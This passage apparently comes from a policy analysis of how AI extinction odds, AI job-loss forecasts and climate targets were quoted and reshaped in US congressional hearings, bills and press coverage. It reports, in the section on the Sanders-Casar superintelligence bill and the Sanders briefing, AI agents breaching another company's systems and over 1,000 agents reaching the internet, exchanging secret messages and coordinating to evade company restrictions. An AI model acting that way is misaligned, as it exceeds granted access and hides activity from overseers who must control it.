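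Bengio did offer one number, saying that the right regulation could cut the chance that a rogue AI appears "by maybe a factor of 100". He called this his calculation but didn't explain it, which makes it a casual risk figure too. Unusually, it describes what a law might achieve rather than the size of the risk. By his ratio, regulation would cut a 20 percent chance of a rogue AI to 0.2 percent, and a 1 percent chance to 0.01 percent. A senator who accepts the ratio has a reason to regulate in either case, though that reason is weaker if the ratio is wrong. Bengio added that the risk would never fall to zero, because some people won't follow the rules.

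At the same hearing, Blumenthal dropped a qualifier that Bengio then restored. Bengio said in his opening statement that human-level AI might be "a few years, or decades" away. Blumenthal later told the witnesses that superhuman AI was perhaps a couple of years off and that they all agreed it wasn't decades away. Bengio answered that the timing was very uncertain and that it might take a few years or "a couple of decades". At a hearing, unlike in a newspaper article, the person whose estimate has been changed is present and can object.

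In June 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on AI. In the transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), speakers discuss losing control of AI at some length, but nobody gives odds of extinction in the opening statements or first rounds of questions. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a date for very powerful AI, late 2026 or early 2027, but no probability that it would end badly.

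Claims can get stronger as they are repeated in a hearing, even when they contain no numbers. Krishnamoorthi displayed a report that OpenAI's chief scientists wanted to "build a bunker before we release AGI". Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official testifying at the hearing, soon referred to Krishnamoorthi's remarks and spoke of AI's architects "purchasing remote bunkers". Beall may have had other reports in mind, but a member who heard only him would think that the people building AI had already bought bunkers.

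Beall and Clark both asked Congress to pay for measurement. Beall wanted a classified programme to test how easily people could lose control of AI systems or turn them into weapons, and Clark wanted more federal capacity to test models. Amodei had warned in 2023 that without ways to measure risk, regulation would be a "rubber stamp". Such tests would give legislators evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's intuition, though they wouldn't produce a probability of extinction.

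### Hinton's odds in a bill

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, has used Hinton's warnings in several forms. In a Senate speech on 25 February 2026, printed in the Congressional Record as *Artificial Intelligence* (Sanders, 2026), he said, without giving a percentage, that Hinton and other experts had told him there was "a real chance that human beings could lose control to AI".

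Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said that the AI revolution will be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and ten times faster. Senator Bernie Sanders multiplied the two numbers and told the Senate that it would have "100 times the impact". But a change that is ten times as big and ten times as fast has ten times the impact, although it brings a hundred times as much change per year. Nobody had measured either of Hassabis's numbers, and multiplying them made them sound larger and better founded.

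A month later Sanders put Hinton's odds into a bill. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a draft dated 24 March, would stop construction of AI data centres until Congress passes laws to make AI safe, share its profits and protect the environment. The bill opens with findings, which give Congress's reasons for acting. One finding lists ten people whose words or plans illustrate the danger. According to Hinton's entry, he believes there is a "10 to 20 percent chance [for artificial intelligence] to wipe us out".

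The draft gives Hinton's odds without saying when he gave them or what period they covered. It partly preserves the condition "if unregulated", which Hinton has sometimes attached to his estimate, because the list as a whole concerns the consequences of "unchecked" AI. The draft does date its figure for Elon Musk's fortune, which it gives as $826.6 billion "as of the date of introduction of this Act".

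The wording is also careful in that Congress would find only that Hinton had stated the odds, which is true, and not that they were correct. The draft leaves out the other famous risk figures. It quotes Musk as saying that AI is like "summoning the demon" and cites Amodei mainly for a forecast about jobs. Hinton's own estimate of more than 50 percent would have been more frightening, so unless Sanders hadn't come across it, he was not looking for the highest number available.

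This is a clear case of arguing from a figure. The odds help justify the moratorium, but the rest of the bill doesn't depend on them and would work the same if Hinton changed his estimate to 2 percent or 60 percent. The moratorium would apply to sites that develop or run AI models at scale, and to sites that can draw more than 20 megawatts and have the power supply or liquid cooling that dense computing equipment needs. It would end when Congress passed the required laws and expressly lifted it.

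*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), the press release for the bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, doesn't mention extinction odds. It quotes Musk, Hassabis and Amodei on their willingness to slow down, in two cases only if others did too. These quotes are probably a stronger argument for a mandatory pause than Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent, because a sceptic can dismiss the estimate as a guess but can't so easily explain why the industry's own leaders would accept a slowdown. Sanders did cite Hinton's figure in a long statement on X while promoting the bill, according to Kashmir Reader.

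### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that he gave up his shares in the company to speak out. Axios reported that his post drew more than 110 million views.

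Coxon's sentence contains no odds. The number came from Evan Hubinger, who publicly backed him. Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) quoted Hubinger's estimate with its time frame: "I personally think it is >10 per cent within the next decade." Samuel Marks, another Anthropic employee, agreed with Coxon without giving a figure. So did Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, although he had published percentages for several kinds of AI disaster in 2023 (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

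| Person | What could happen | How likely | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI kills everyone | "could" | By the end of the decade |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | More than 10% | Within the next decade |
| Marks | Human extinction | "could" | In the next few years |
| Christiano | "Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" | "Meaningful risk" | "In the very near term" |

These four warnings came within about two days and are easy to confuse. "By the end of the decade" leaves about four years and "within the next decade" leaves ten, but the phrases sound almost the same. Combining Coxon's date with Hubinger's number gives a chance of more than 10 percent by 2030, which neither man stated. Shendruk's article may have shortened Hubinger's horizon this way. Solender instead lengthened Coxon's by six years, summing up the warnings as a claim that AI could end humanity "in the next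 decade".

Christiano's statement was also conditional. He wrote that he expected people to lose control of superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, if companies built it "without more robust alignment", meaning better ways of making AI do what people intend. He added that if that happened, most people could die. The condition gives legislators something to act on, which an unconditional percentage doesn't.

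### What members of Congress did with the warnings

Dozens of members, most of them Democrats, called for action within days. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona wrote that "Washington needs to wake up and take this seriously". Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican from Florida, asked for a special session of the House on AI. Johnny Olszewski, a Democrat from Maryland, told Solender that Congress should "act with urgency". Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, pointed on television to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks". His committee oversees the Commerce Department, where the government's AI safety researchers work.

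None of these remarks includes Hubinger's number. The members were responding to the claim that people who build AI think it could kill everyone, and they would probably have responded similarly if he had written 5 percent or 30 percent.

The number may still have helped the warning spread. Axios judged that it became "vastly more explosive" once Hubinger joined in. But Hubinger added both a percentage and the support of a senior researcher who still worked at the company, so it's impossible to tell from this episode which mattered more. Coxon's post evidently attracted attention without a percentage.

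The response was also less decisive than it sounded. The House was due to sit for only four more days before the November elections. Its Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centres and gave no sign of wanting anything broader. Many Democrats talked about acting in 2027 if they won a majority. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI, which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had pitched privately to his party's House leaders. Most of Solender's sources thought the proposal had a decent chance, though some members feared the committee would take work away from existing ones.

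Sanders invited senators to a private briefing on 16 September. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, listed the speakers as Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and the independent researcher Ajeya Cotra. Cotra had investigated a security breach in which OpenAI's AI agents got into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was on the programme. Senators who distrust predictions would have had more reason to listen to Cotra's account of what some AI systems had done than to Hinton's account of how worried he was.

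### Which proposals came first

The best-known plan of that month came before the warnings. Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced a proposal to ban superintelligence on 3 September, five days before Coxon's post. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported it at the time and noted that the two hadn't yet released the full text. Solender's article of 11 September nevertheless lists Sanders's promise of a bill among the ideas that members had floated since the warnings, so a reader could easily conclude that Coxon and Hubinger had prompted it.

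*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, gives no extinction odds and argues mainly from recent incidents. In July, it emerged that more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents had found a way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions, and that OpenAI had taken nearly two weeks to notice. The announcement also notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had each promised to pause or stop development if their safeguards proved inadequate. Legislators can check these claims against company records and companies can dispute them with evidence, but nobody can do either with extinction odds of "10 to 20 percent".

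Lieu's proposal probably came first as well. He and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, had introduced a bill that would make developers give every AI system a "kill switch" that a person could activate. They are unlikely to have drafted it in response to Coxon, because Solender described Lieu as already pushing the bill by 11 September and the House had been in recess all week. As Solender describes it, the requirement would not depend on how likely anyone thinks a disaster is. Moran reacted cautiously to the warnings, writing that "we need AI to flourish" and calling for prudent policymaking.

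The developments that seem new after 8 September are mostly procedural, namely Luna's special session and Gallego's public call for a select committee. This is typical of legislatures, since drafting a serious bill takes longer than three days. The warnings could bring attention and supporters to existing bills, but they can't have caused the sponsors to write them.

### The numbers in the Sanders-Casar bill

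Sanders and Casar released the text on 23 September. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that it defines superintelligence as either a system that outperforms people in most domains or tasks, or any system that could plan and bring about humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Nobody could build or deploy either kind. Work on other advanced systems would stop until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules, and companies would then need a charter from the department. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

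The warnings may have slightly changed the bill's wording. On 3 September, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, described the second kind of system as one that could bring about the "disempowerment of humanity", for example by overthrowing the US government. Three weeks later the definition also covered humanity's destruction. The sponsors may have added destruction because so many people were by then talking about extinction, or it may have been in their draft all along and left out of the summary for brevity.

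The bill uses the amount of calculation that goes into training an advanced system, not the odds of extinction, to decide whether the pause applies. The threshold is 10^25 operations. A regulator can estimate a system's total from the chips a company used and how long it ran them. In his February speech, Sanders said that training the most advanced systems would soon take an octillion (10^27) calculations, a hundred times the threshold.

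Both definitions of superintelligence concern what a system can do, not how likely it is to do it. The bill would ban an AI that could carry out a plan to destroy humanity even if there were only a one-in-a-million chance of it ever trying. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a further ban on systems with certain warning signs, which are also abilities, such as being able to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Two officials could apply the tests in the same way even if one had a p(doom) of 1 percent and the other had one of 50 percent.

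A law that did depend on probability would look more like the safety rules for nuclear reactors. At the 2023 hearing, Russell told senators he believed reactor designers originally had to show that a major core accident would happen no more than once in 10,000 years, and that the requirement later rose to a million years and then 10 million. Hubinger's estimate of 10 percent in a decade concerns a far worse event and, spread evenly, comes to about once in 95 years. That is roughly 100,000 times as often as the strictest reactor standard Russell described would allow.

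Failure odds for reactors and extinction odds for AI come from very different kinds of work. A reactor designer can estimate how often each pump and valve fails and calculate how the failures might combine. Russell argued that progress on reactors took real understanding of materials and designs, and that the understanding of AI systems was in its infancy. If Congress told AI companies to prove that their chance of causing extinction was below one in 10 million a year, nobody would know how to calculate it, and a company might just hire someone whose personal estimate, or p(doom), was low.

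The odds still matter when members decide how to vote. A ban on superintelligence would also give up whatever good such a system could do, and Casar himself spoke of AI's potential for "medical breakthroughs". Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million might reasonably oppose a ban for that reason, while someone who puts it at 10 percent probably wouldn't. Sanders made his case to reporters without a percentage, saying that the industry's leaders admitted they were losing control and comparing the possible harm to Chernobyl or a pandemic. Casar objected to letting companies rely on what Roll Call described as "their own risk tolerance", on the grounds that no other industry works that way. His argument is about who should decide how much risk is acceptable, and it would hold at almost any non-negligible odds.

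Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, said that on the current path of development the "most likely outcome" was an existential catastrophe. The probability of the most likely outcome can be below 50 percent. If someone gave three possible futures probabilities of 40, 35 and 25 percent, the first would be the most likely. Scholz's claim was also conditional on the current path, which a ban is supposed to change.

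Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Brendan Steinhauser heads the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that wants more regulation. He praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but thought that "a more measured approach is necessary".

### Politicians who heard the warnings and discounted them

Alarming predictions can also make a legislator trust the speaker less. An anonymous senior Democrat on one House committee told Solender that Coxon was wrong, and that anyone who comes with "extreme predictions like that usually undermines their credibility". This is one person's reaction to a post with no percentage in it, but it is reasonable if bold predictions have usually been wrong. A member who thinks excitable people issue such warnings whether or not a disaster is coming will hardly change their estimate of the risk.

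A campaigner who chooses a high extinction estimate to get attention may persuade legislators who were already inclined to listen but risks losing the rest. Press coverage will mostly show the first group, because they are the ones posting about it.

President Donald Trump also dismissed the danger, and his opposition matters more because he can veto a bill. Reuters reported that he said on 10 September that he had no concerns about AI leading to human extinction. Four days later, according to the Associated Press, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". He gave no odds to compare with Hubinger's. At the United Nations the following week, he rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI and described the technology as a race with China, adding that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". A president who sees AI as a race could accept that it is dangerous and still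 refuse to slow down if he thought it more dangerous for China to win.

The unnamed Democrat's position ended up closer to that of the alarmed members than the remark about credibility suggests. The lawmaker said that Congress needed "a better handle" on AI and that a select committee was a good idea, partly because it would save other members' staff from having to learn the subject.

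## Executives' forecasts of job losses in policy debate

Forecasts of job losses can be checked within years against monthly government employment data, unlike estimates of extinction risk, which nobody could check against the outcome in time to use the answer. The best-known job forecast came from Dario Amodei in May 2025. Members of Congress soon began discussing it, and by late 2026 there were eighteen months of data to compare it with.

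### What Amodei told Axios

Axios published Amodei's forecast on 28 May 2025, after an interview in San Francisco. Its columnists paraphrased him as saying that "AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and could "spike unemployment to 10-20% in the next one to five years". The only job-loss figure they quoted directly from him came in a scenario where AI cures cancer, the economy grows by 10 percent a year "and 20% of people don't have jobs". He must have meant the unemployment rate, because about 40 percent of American adults already have no job, most of them retired, studying or not looking for one.

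Amodei gave no calculation. He reasoned that AI models were improving quickly and that companies would soon go from using them to help staff to using them to replace staff, perhaps in "a couple of years or less". Anthropic's research at the time found that people mostly used AI for help. He was open about his purpose, telling the columnists that "the first step is warn". The forecast is therefore a casual risk figure, although it specifies a time horizon and describes a much clearer event than his 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly".

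Amodei's forecast used the word "could", which covers a 5 percent chance as well as an 80 percent one, and people who repeated the forecast often dropped the word. Morris (2025) kept "could" in Fortune's report the same day but shortened "one to five years" to "within five years". Three days later, Harrison (2025) wrote in *The Coming White Collar Unemployment Wave* that Amodei had predicted AI "would" wipe out the jobs, and gave only the top of the unemployment range. When Amodei wrote about the subject again in a January 2026 essay, Fortune (2026) noted that headlines had emphasized his prediction that half of these jobs "will be eliminated".

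Other executives have made broader claims with even less support. Senator Bernie Sanders's staff collected several in the Senate HELP Committee's *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025). Jim Farley, the head of Ford, said that AI could eliminate "literally half" of American white-collar jobs within a decade, whereas Amodei had limited his forecast to entry-level work. Elon Musk said that "probably none of us will have a job" and gave no date.

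The same collection includes a much more useful forecast. JPMorgan Chase told investors that it expected the number of people in its operations division to fall by about 10 percent over five years while the business grew by more than 25 percent. If 90 percent of the staff handle 125 percent of the work, each person handles about 39 percent more (1.25/0.9 ≈ 1.39), which roughly matches the bank's figure of over 40 percent. The forecast covers a group the bank can count and has a set date, and the bank controls the hiring.

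A forecast can also be too easy to satisfy. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said on a podcast in 2025 that a "drop in white-collar workers" was very likely within two years and almost certain within five, as Fortune (2025) reported. He didn't say how large the drop would be. By one count, white-collar employment had been falling since 2023, so even a small further decline would prove him right.

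### The estimate of nearly 100 million jobs

In October 2025, Sanders's staff on the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee made their own estimate that AI and automation could replace 97 million American jobs in ten years. That is almost two-thirds of the about 152 million jobs the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted in 2023, the year of the employment figures the staff used.

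The staff took 15,638 detailed tasks, covering 774 occupations, from a federal database of occupations. They asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to rate how far technology could automate each task within ten years: not at all, with a human involved, partly or fully. They then averaged the ratings for each occupation, giving core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones. They converted each average into a percentage of workers displaced, multiplied it by the number of workers in the occupation, and added up the results.

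Suppose an occupation employs a million people and has two core tasks and one supplemental task. If the model rates one core task as fully automatable (1), the other as partly automatable (say 0.5) and the supplemental task as not automatable (0), the average is:

(2 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) / 5 = 60%

If the staff converted the average directly into a share of workers, they would count 600,000 jobs as lost. The 0.5 is invented, because the staff didn't explain what value they gave each rating or how they made this conversion. Both choices could change the total by tens of millions of jobs.

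The bigger problem is how the estimate converts automated tasks into lost jobs. Employers who automate 60 percent of an occupation's tasks might cut 60 percent of its workers, or keep them all and sell more. The estimate also leaves out any new jobs, and the staff did not say whether people who know the occupations checked the model's ratings. Yet their table gives losses to the last digit, such as 3,310,372 fast food and counter workers, which is more precise than the method can support.

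The staff quoted a 2023 estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that AI had the potential to automate activities taking up 60 to 70 percent of employees' time. But in *Workforce in motion*, also for McKinsey, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimated that about 11 million American workers, with a range of 6 to 16 million, may have to leave declining occupations over the next decade. They also thought the economy could create more jobs than automation replaces. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI and its estimate may be too rosy, but the two figures show that a large potential for automation needn't mean a similar loss of jobs.

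Sanders's staff clearly disclosed ChatGPT's role in the summary and labelled their tables "ChatGPT's prediction". They acknowledged the model's "inherent limitations" and called the result "one potential future" in which companies push aggressively to replace workers. The title gives the total but doesn't mention ChatGPT or the assumption about companies' behaviour.

| Where the total appeared | What happened to it |
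|---|---|
| Axios | The headline credits a "Senate Dem report"; the article calls the analysis "ChatGPT-based" |
| The Hill | The headline credits a "Senate report"; the article explains that Democratic staff asked ChatGPT |
| FOX 29 | The article describes the analysis as "partly informed" by ChatGPT |
| The Daily Beast | "Nearly 100 million" in the article becomes "more than 100M" in the headline |

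Most of these reporters mentioned the chatbot, in Axios' *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds* (2025), The Hill's *Almost 100M jobs could be lost to AI, automation*, FOX 29's *Senate report warns AI could eliminate 100M American jobs in next decade* and The Daily Beast's *Bernie Sanders Warns AI Could Eliminate More Than 100M Jobs*. But someone who read only the headlines would have thought that the Senate, or at least its Democrats, had calculated the number. "Partly informed" also understates the model's role, since every job in the total depends on its ratings.

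Sanders went further than his staff in a statement reprinted in Information for Practice's *As big tech oligarchs wage war on workers* (2025). He presented the total as the report's finding and added, "I am afraid it may be an underestimate," though his staff had given no reason to think it was too low.

The staff used the total to argue for a 32-hour week, a tax on robots, worker representation on company boards and many other measures, but none of these proposals would change if the total were 20 million. Sanders had already introduced a bill for a 32-hour week in 2024. The staff used Amodei's forecast in the same way, but they put Axios' paraphrase of it in quotation marks as if he had said it.

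### Bills on reporting, benefits and training

In November 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, and Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off and how many vacancies they had left unfilled because of AI. Announcing the bill, Hawley said experts projected that AI could drive unemployment to 10 to 20 percent in the next five years. He did not name the experts, but the range is almost certainly Amodei's. Hawley used the figure to argue for the bill, but the bill's reporting requirements do not depend on it.

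A month later, Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced a second bill on data with the support of John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat. According to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026), the bill would add questions about AI to federal surveys, set up a research hub in the Labor Department and require employers to disclose whether AI played a part in a mass layoff. Roll Call reports that at a hearing on the subject in July 2026, both senators argued from gaps in existing statistics rather than from forecasts, and most of the expert witnesses played down mass unemployment.

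The bills on benefits and training cost more, but their sponsors do not seem to rely more heavily on predictions. Senator Mark Kelly's bill of September 2026 would pay for training and a stronger safety net through a fund financed by the AI industry. In an endorsement included in the Office of Sen. Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), Arizona's attorney general backed preparation for changes "we can't yet predict". A month later Senator Ron Wyden put forward a bill under which a sharp rise in unemployment would let people draw benefits for 52 weeks, twice as long as usual, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. The increase would depend on measured unemployment, so the bill would work equally well if Amodei's forecast were badly wrong.

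Sanders's data centre bill of March 2026 uses both Amodei's jobs forecast and Hinton's odds to argue its case. None of these proposals is known to use a predicted number of lost jobs in its rules or budget.

Amodei's company has taken the same approach as Wyden. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed policies that become more generous as measured unemployment rises, with one tier at about 5 percent and another at about 10. Its staff wrote that AI may displace some workers, "though we cannot say how much". The higher tier matches the low end of Amodei's forecast. To adopt the plan, a government would need to agree on how to respond to 10 percent unemployment, but not on whether unemployment will get that high.

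### What has happened to jobs so far

The evidence most awkward for Amodei comes from Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics. In March 2026, *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) ranked occupations by how much of their work AI could do and how much of it people were actually using AI to do. It found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers. McCrory updated the analysis in July and reached the same result, according to *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Unemployment was 4.2 percent in June, and there were about as many job openings as unemployed people. McCrory did see weaker hiring of young people in exposed occupations.

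One limitation of this evidence is that official statistics assign unemployed people to an occupation by their last job, so a graduate who has never found work doesn't appear in the unemployment rate for accountants or programmers. If AI mainly stops companies from hiring beginners, unemployment by occupation is a poor measure of its effect.

Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that researchers at the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States in November 2026 than pre-pandemic growth would have predicted. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attributed the gap to hires that companies never made rather than to layoffs, but warned that high interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it.

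The size of the gap also depends on the trend chosen. Gad Levanon, Burning Glass's chief economist, had earlier put it at roughly 3 million in *Three Million Missing Jobs*, using growth of 1.9 percent a year from 2015 to 2019 and a somewhat different group of industries. The November estimate used the slower growth from 2005 to 2019. Starting from 30 million jobs, seven years of growth at 1.9 percent instead of 1.3 percent adds about 1.4 million jobs to the expected total, and so to the number counted as "missing". The fall of 700,000 is a count and doesn't depend on any trend. RAISE US also has an interest in the subject, since it is a nonprofit that wants to help workers displaced by AI, according to ABC News' *AI is plowing through the workplace* (2026).

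The people Amodei was most worried about do seem to be struggling. A Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), found that among new graduates with the degrees most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent, partly because more of them took jobs in lower-paying industries. But Edlich and Slok's *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026) compared 321 occupations before and after 2023 and found no detectable effect on employment. It did find weaker wage growth where people used AI most, but chiefly among low earners, which is hard to reconcile with forecasts of office job losses. Roosevelt Institute researchers point out in *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened* (2026) that hiring of teenagers for seasonal work also slowed, in industries that AI has hardly affected.

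These studies measure different things, so they conflict less than their headlines suggest. Hiring of young graduates into work exposed to AI has probably weakened, and AI is one of several plausible causes. Burning Glass found a shortfall of about 4.5 percent of the jobs it expected, which is far less than half.

### When the forecast would fail

Some commentators already treat the forecasts as wrong. Hallas (2026), in *Big Tech's negative take on AI economic future sparks questions*, reported experts' view in October that the jobs picture had turned out far better than forecast. That is true so far, but the five-year forecast period hasn't ended. Axios described a change that would come slowly and then almost overnight, so eighteen calm months are only weak evidence against it. Unemployment was 4.2 percent in June 2026 and would have to rise by about 1.5 points a year to reach 10 percent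 by the end of the period. It rose faster than that in the recession that began in late 2007.

| Forecast | It fails if | By |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: unemployment of 10 to 20 percent | The US rate never reaches 10 percent | End of May 2030 |
| Amodei: half of entry-level white-collar jobs lost | Employment in those jobs falls by less than half from its May 2025 level | End of May 2030 |
| Farley: half of all white-collar jobs lost | Employment in those jobs falls by less than half | Mid-2035 |
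| Sanders's staff: 97 million jobs replaced | Companies push hard to automate and replace far fewer | October 2035 |
| McCrory: no noticeable rise in unemployment due to AI | AI noticeably raises unemployment | July 2027 |

These tests depend on taking the forecasts at face value. Someone defending Amodei could answer that he only said "could", and that if he meant a 20 percent chance, the forecast should fail four times out of five. He also repeated it in January 2026, which could move the deadline to January 2031. A financial crisis, rather than AI, might also push unemployment above 10 percent. McCrory's forecast has an earlier deadline but is also hard to test, because he didn't say how large a "noticeable" rise would be.

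"Entry-level white-collar jobs" isn't an official category either, so someone would have to fix a list of occupations and an age group before the results come in. The choice matters because, under a narrow definition, half the jobs could disappear without unemployment reaching Amodei's range of 10 to 20 percent. The American labour force is about 170 million people, so raising unemployment from 4.2 to 10 percent would take about 10 million more unemployed people, and raising it to 20 percent about 27 million. But the Burning Glass count includes only about 32 million white-collar jobs at all levels. If a third of them are entry-level, losing half of those would put about 5 million people out of work and raise unemployment to a little over 7 percent. A wider definition, including office staff in hospitals and schools, would raise that estimate, as would knock-on losses elsewhere.

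Amodei's account has also shifted. In May 2026 he argued that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, people will do the other 10 percent and become ten times as productive. Employment then stays the same if customers want ten times as much of the work, but if they want only twice as much, employers need a fifth of the workers. A month later he again warned of lasting job losses. In September Anthropic set out three levels of disruption, and Jassem (2026), in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*, put a loss within four years in the headline. A set of scenarios like this is easier to plan with than a single statement of what could happen, as long as readers remember all three.

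### Whether the number led to better data

Amodei's defenders can argue that an unsupported number did some good if it pushed the government to measure what AI is doing to jobs. The best evidence for this is that Hawley, in his statement, gave the 10 to 20 percent range as a reason for requiring companies to report. Hawley and Warner introduced their bill within six months of the Axios interview, and Banks introduced his a month later.

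The timing is consistent with the forecast having prompted the bills, but doesn't show that it did. Hickenlooper's argument that "informed policy starts with good data" would hold without any forecast, and economists were also asking for better statistics on AI in 2025. The effect so far is small. Banks and Hickenlooper were still asking for support in July 2026, and the Census Bureau's researchers studied graduates without either bill.

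A frightening forecast may also distort some of the data collected in response to it. Both bills rely in part on employers to say when AI caused a layoff. The Roosevelt Institute's researchers note that companies have used the story of AI destroying jobs to justify layoffs, and a forecast that AI will replace half of all entry-level workers gives executives a respectable excuse for cuts made for other reasons. A company worried about its reputation might instead blame the economy for layoffs that AI caused.

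Liya Palagashvili, a labour economist who testified at the July hearing, proposed that the government link companies' survey answers about their use of AI to their hiring and wages, and add occupations to the wage records that employers already file. Researchers could then compare companies that use AI with similar ones that don't, without asking them why they let people go. They would also see jobs that companies stopped filling, which a count of mass layoffs would miss.

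## Climate figures that reached policy

Extinction odds and job forecasts are too recent for anyone to know what policymakers will eventually do with them. Climate figures have a longer history. Some began as rough guesses or interview remarks, and one of the guesses ended up in a treaty. Climate policy also has a standing body that can check such figures, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Two United Nations agencies set it up in 1988, and it regularly assesses published research for governments.

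### How two degrees became the limit

In the mid-1970s William Nordhaus, a young Yale economist who later won a Nobel prize, spent a year at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna. He told IIASA (2019) that he shared an office with a climatologist, who asked whether he knew about climate change. "Well, a little bit, not much," Nordhaus answered.

Nordhaus (1975), in *Can We Control Carbon Dioxide?*, reasoned that warming should stay well within the normal range of long-term variation. According to his sources, global temperature varied by about 5°C between climate types, and the present climate was already near the top of that range. Warming of more than "2 or 3°C" above the current average would therefore exceed anything observed for several hundred thousand years.

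The limit he actually used in his model was a doubling of carbon dioxide, which researchers then expected to cause 0.6 to 2.4°C of warming. He knew of no earlier attempt to set such a standard. He called his standards "rough guesses" and wasn't certain he had judged even the desired direction of change correctly.

Later accounts simplified Nordhaus's figure. Carbon Brief's *Two degrees* (2014) quotes his passage about 2 or 3 degrees but summarises it as a warning about more than two. The later policy limit is also stricter because it counts warming from pre-industrial times, whereas Nordhaus counted from the temperature of his own day. Hong Kong Observatory's *What is the "2°C Target"?* puts the warming up to the 1990s at about 0.6°C, which left about 1.4°C before the limit.

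Others arrived at the same number in different ways. In 1990 researchers at the Stockholm Environment Institute suggested limiting warming to two degrees, but warned that exceeding even one degree might cause rapid and unpredictable damage. In 1995 a council advising the German government also chose two degrees, based on the temperatures humans had lived through over the past 130,000 years. Pielke, in *The Two Degree Temperature Target is Arbitrary and Untethered*, traces the modern limit directly to that council, whereas the Hong Kong Observatory credits studies of climate impacts in an IPCC report. Cointe, Ravon and Guérin (2011), in *2°C*, conclude that the number has no clear origin. They describe people in several fields citing it at about the same time, for different reasons, until so many had cited it that it became hard to challenge.

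The European Union's environment ministers adopted a limit of 2 degrees of warming above the pre-industrial level in 1996. They said that carbon dioxide should therefore stay below 550 parts per million, about double the pre-industrial concentration. The EU then said little about the limit until it revived the proposal in 2005.

In the *Copenhagen Accord* (2009), a short political agreement reached under the UN climate convention (UNFCCC), world leaders took up the 2°C limit, recognising "the scientific view" that warming should stay below it. The sentence gives no baseline and credits scientists with a recommendation they hadn't made. Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues point out in *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target* that no scientific assessment ever defended or recommended a particular target, and that the IPCC's mandate doesn't allow it to prescribe policy. Governments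 restored the baseline at Cancun a year later, when they formally committed to the limit.

The Accord also called for a review by 2015 that would consider a limit of 1.5°C. Over 70 experts took part in the review's discussions, which ran from June 2013 to February 2015. According to UNFCCC's *Report on the structured expert dialogue on the 2013–2015 review* (2015), the world had already warmed by about 0.85°C, and some of the effects were more than many people could adapt to. The report rejected the idea of 2°C as a "guardrail" within which everyone is safe. It recommended treating the limit as a "defence line" and said that less warming would be better. In Paris that December, governments agreed to hold warming "well below" 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C.

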